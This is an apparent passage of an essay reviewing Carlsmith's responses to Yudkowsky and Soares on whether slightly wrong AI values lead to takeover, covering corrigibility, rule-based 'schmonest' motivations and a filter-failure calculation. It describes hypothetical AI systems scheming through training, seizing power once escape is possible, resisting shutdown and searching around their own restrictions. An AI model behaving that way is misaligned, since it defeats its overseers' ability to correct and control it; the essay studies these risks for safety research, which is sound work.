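This argument correctly describes what an agent would take if taking it had no downside, but it doesn't settle what the agent would risk. Suppose an AI can get 99% of its greatest possible utility from resources that people would willingly give it, and the last 1% only by taking over the world. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources, and which now has a millionth of the total, should try at any chance above one in a million. Both would take over if success were certain and had no downside.

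Whether the drive is linear or saturating matters a great deal when takeover is risky, but very little when it is easy. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume takeover is easy. If an attempt has significant downsides for the AI, its dislike of the necessary means, its fear of failure or its contentment with what it has could outweigh a modest desire for more.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them gives an AI a needless reason to work against people. Developers could satisfy these preferences as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. The article acknowledges that this doesn't scale indefinitely, since AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity might still take control even to get things that require few resources.

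### Does the argument apply to people?

Carlsmith also asks why people with different values are safe for one another if slightly different values lead to worthless futures. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endless repetition of a wonderful experience, or with life in a machine that simulates one. Their ideal futures would be worth almost nothing by the standard of *Value is Fragile*.

People who agree in daily life may want very different things at the extreme. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They would agree about most charities, but classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such values to train lines that share a track through the city centre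 but end on opposite sides of the map.

Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A person changes a little after reading a book or falling in love, so each of us could trust the future only to our present self. He doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky. The argument from extremal Goodhart, as people usually state it, fails to specify how different two sets of values must be before optimising hard for one gives bad results by the standards of the other.

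Defenders of the claim that values are fragile could reply that humans would come to agree if they reflected long enough, an empirical claim that nobody has established. They could also say that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Carlsmith accepts that this difference is real. But the case for danger then depends on how strange an AI's drives are, rather than on the claim that any slight error is fatal.

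The more two sets of values differ, the less optimisation it takes for them to lead to very different outcomes. Even a moderate effort to turn matter into paperclips leaves little room for people. Two sets of values that agree about nearly every familiar case lead to very different outcomes only when an agent searches far beyond those cases. People have never had to trust anyone with the power to rearrange the universe, so we can infer little from how they have lived together about what would happen if one of them had it.

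The claim also fails for some values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be content with a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. An agent that gives real weight to what others want would leave them something they value, although Carlsmith grants that this kind of niceness may be hard to get right. Many people feel that a balance of power among several agents would also help. Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for this, but leaves the possibility open.

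### Agents that reject actions instead of maximising outcomes

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts the fragility claim for agents that optimise extremely hard for long-term outcomes. He agrees that the result will be roughly worthless if their goals aren't exactly right and don't give significant weight to anything that is. But he denies that a safe AI has to be this kind of agent.

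Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, whose values are good enough that people could let it run the future without correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but doesn't take over. Carlsmith wants something close to the corrigible kind: an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist being shut down. Perfect long-term values would not produce this behaviour, because an AI that had them would also have a reason to take control to bring about the right future.

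Carlsmith compares using an image classifier to recognise cats in unfamiliar pictures with using it to produce the most cat-like image possible. He expects recognition to work with a less accurate concept of a cat, because nothing pushes the concept to its extreme. An AI could treat honesty in the same way, discarding any action that isn't honest enough and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

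Suppose training gives the AI a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". Schmonesty might still rule out the same dangerous actions, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty agree about almost every real case. Even if the AI looked for the most schmonest action, that action need not involve taking over the world. Carlsmith knows of arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless outcomes, but of no similar argument that slightly wrong standards for actions lead to catastrophic power-seeking.

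He concedes that companies will want AI systems that can pursue results such as making money over years, and that those systems will have some reason to look for ways around their own restrictions. AI researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may find a route to power that doesn't technically involve lying.

A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the AI's options. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. If the AI has N dangerous plans available, the chance that at least one gets through is

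1 − 0.999ᴺ

This is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000, and over 99.99% for 10,000. The comparison with cat pictures holds only while nothing searches for the filter's mistakes. Carlsmith acknowledges that small errors are a serious problem when a rule has to restrain another drive towards outcomes. His case therefore relies on keeping the number of dangerous options small, while Yudkowsky and Soares's case relies on a superintelligence having a great many dangerous options.

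It is also hard to decide how strong a restriction should be. If it is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it. If honesty, for example, has absolute priority, the AI may put all its effort into reducing a tiny chance of saying something false, and be of little use for anything else.

Carlsmith is also very worried about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training and testing so that it can gain power later. Even without scheming, an AI that has behaved well may stop doing so the first time it has a real option to seize power. One reader of the essay replied that a reward-seeking AI would naturally behave well while it couldn't escape human control, and stop once it could.

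Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's intelligence and wider options to constantly put it in situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it has no dangerous options, and then test it thoroughly at its new level. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that even the AI couldn't tell which cases were checked.

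Carlsmith is mainly optimistic about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems to refuse power if they have strange drives, and he wants that research to find an alternative before anyone has to try.
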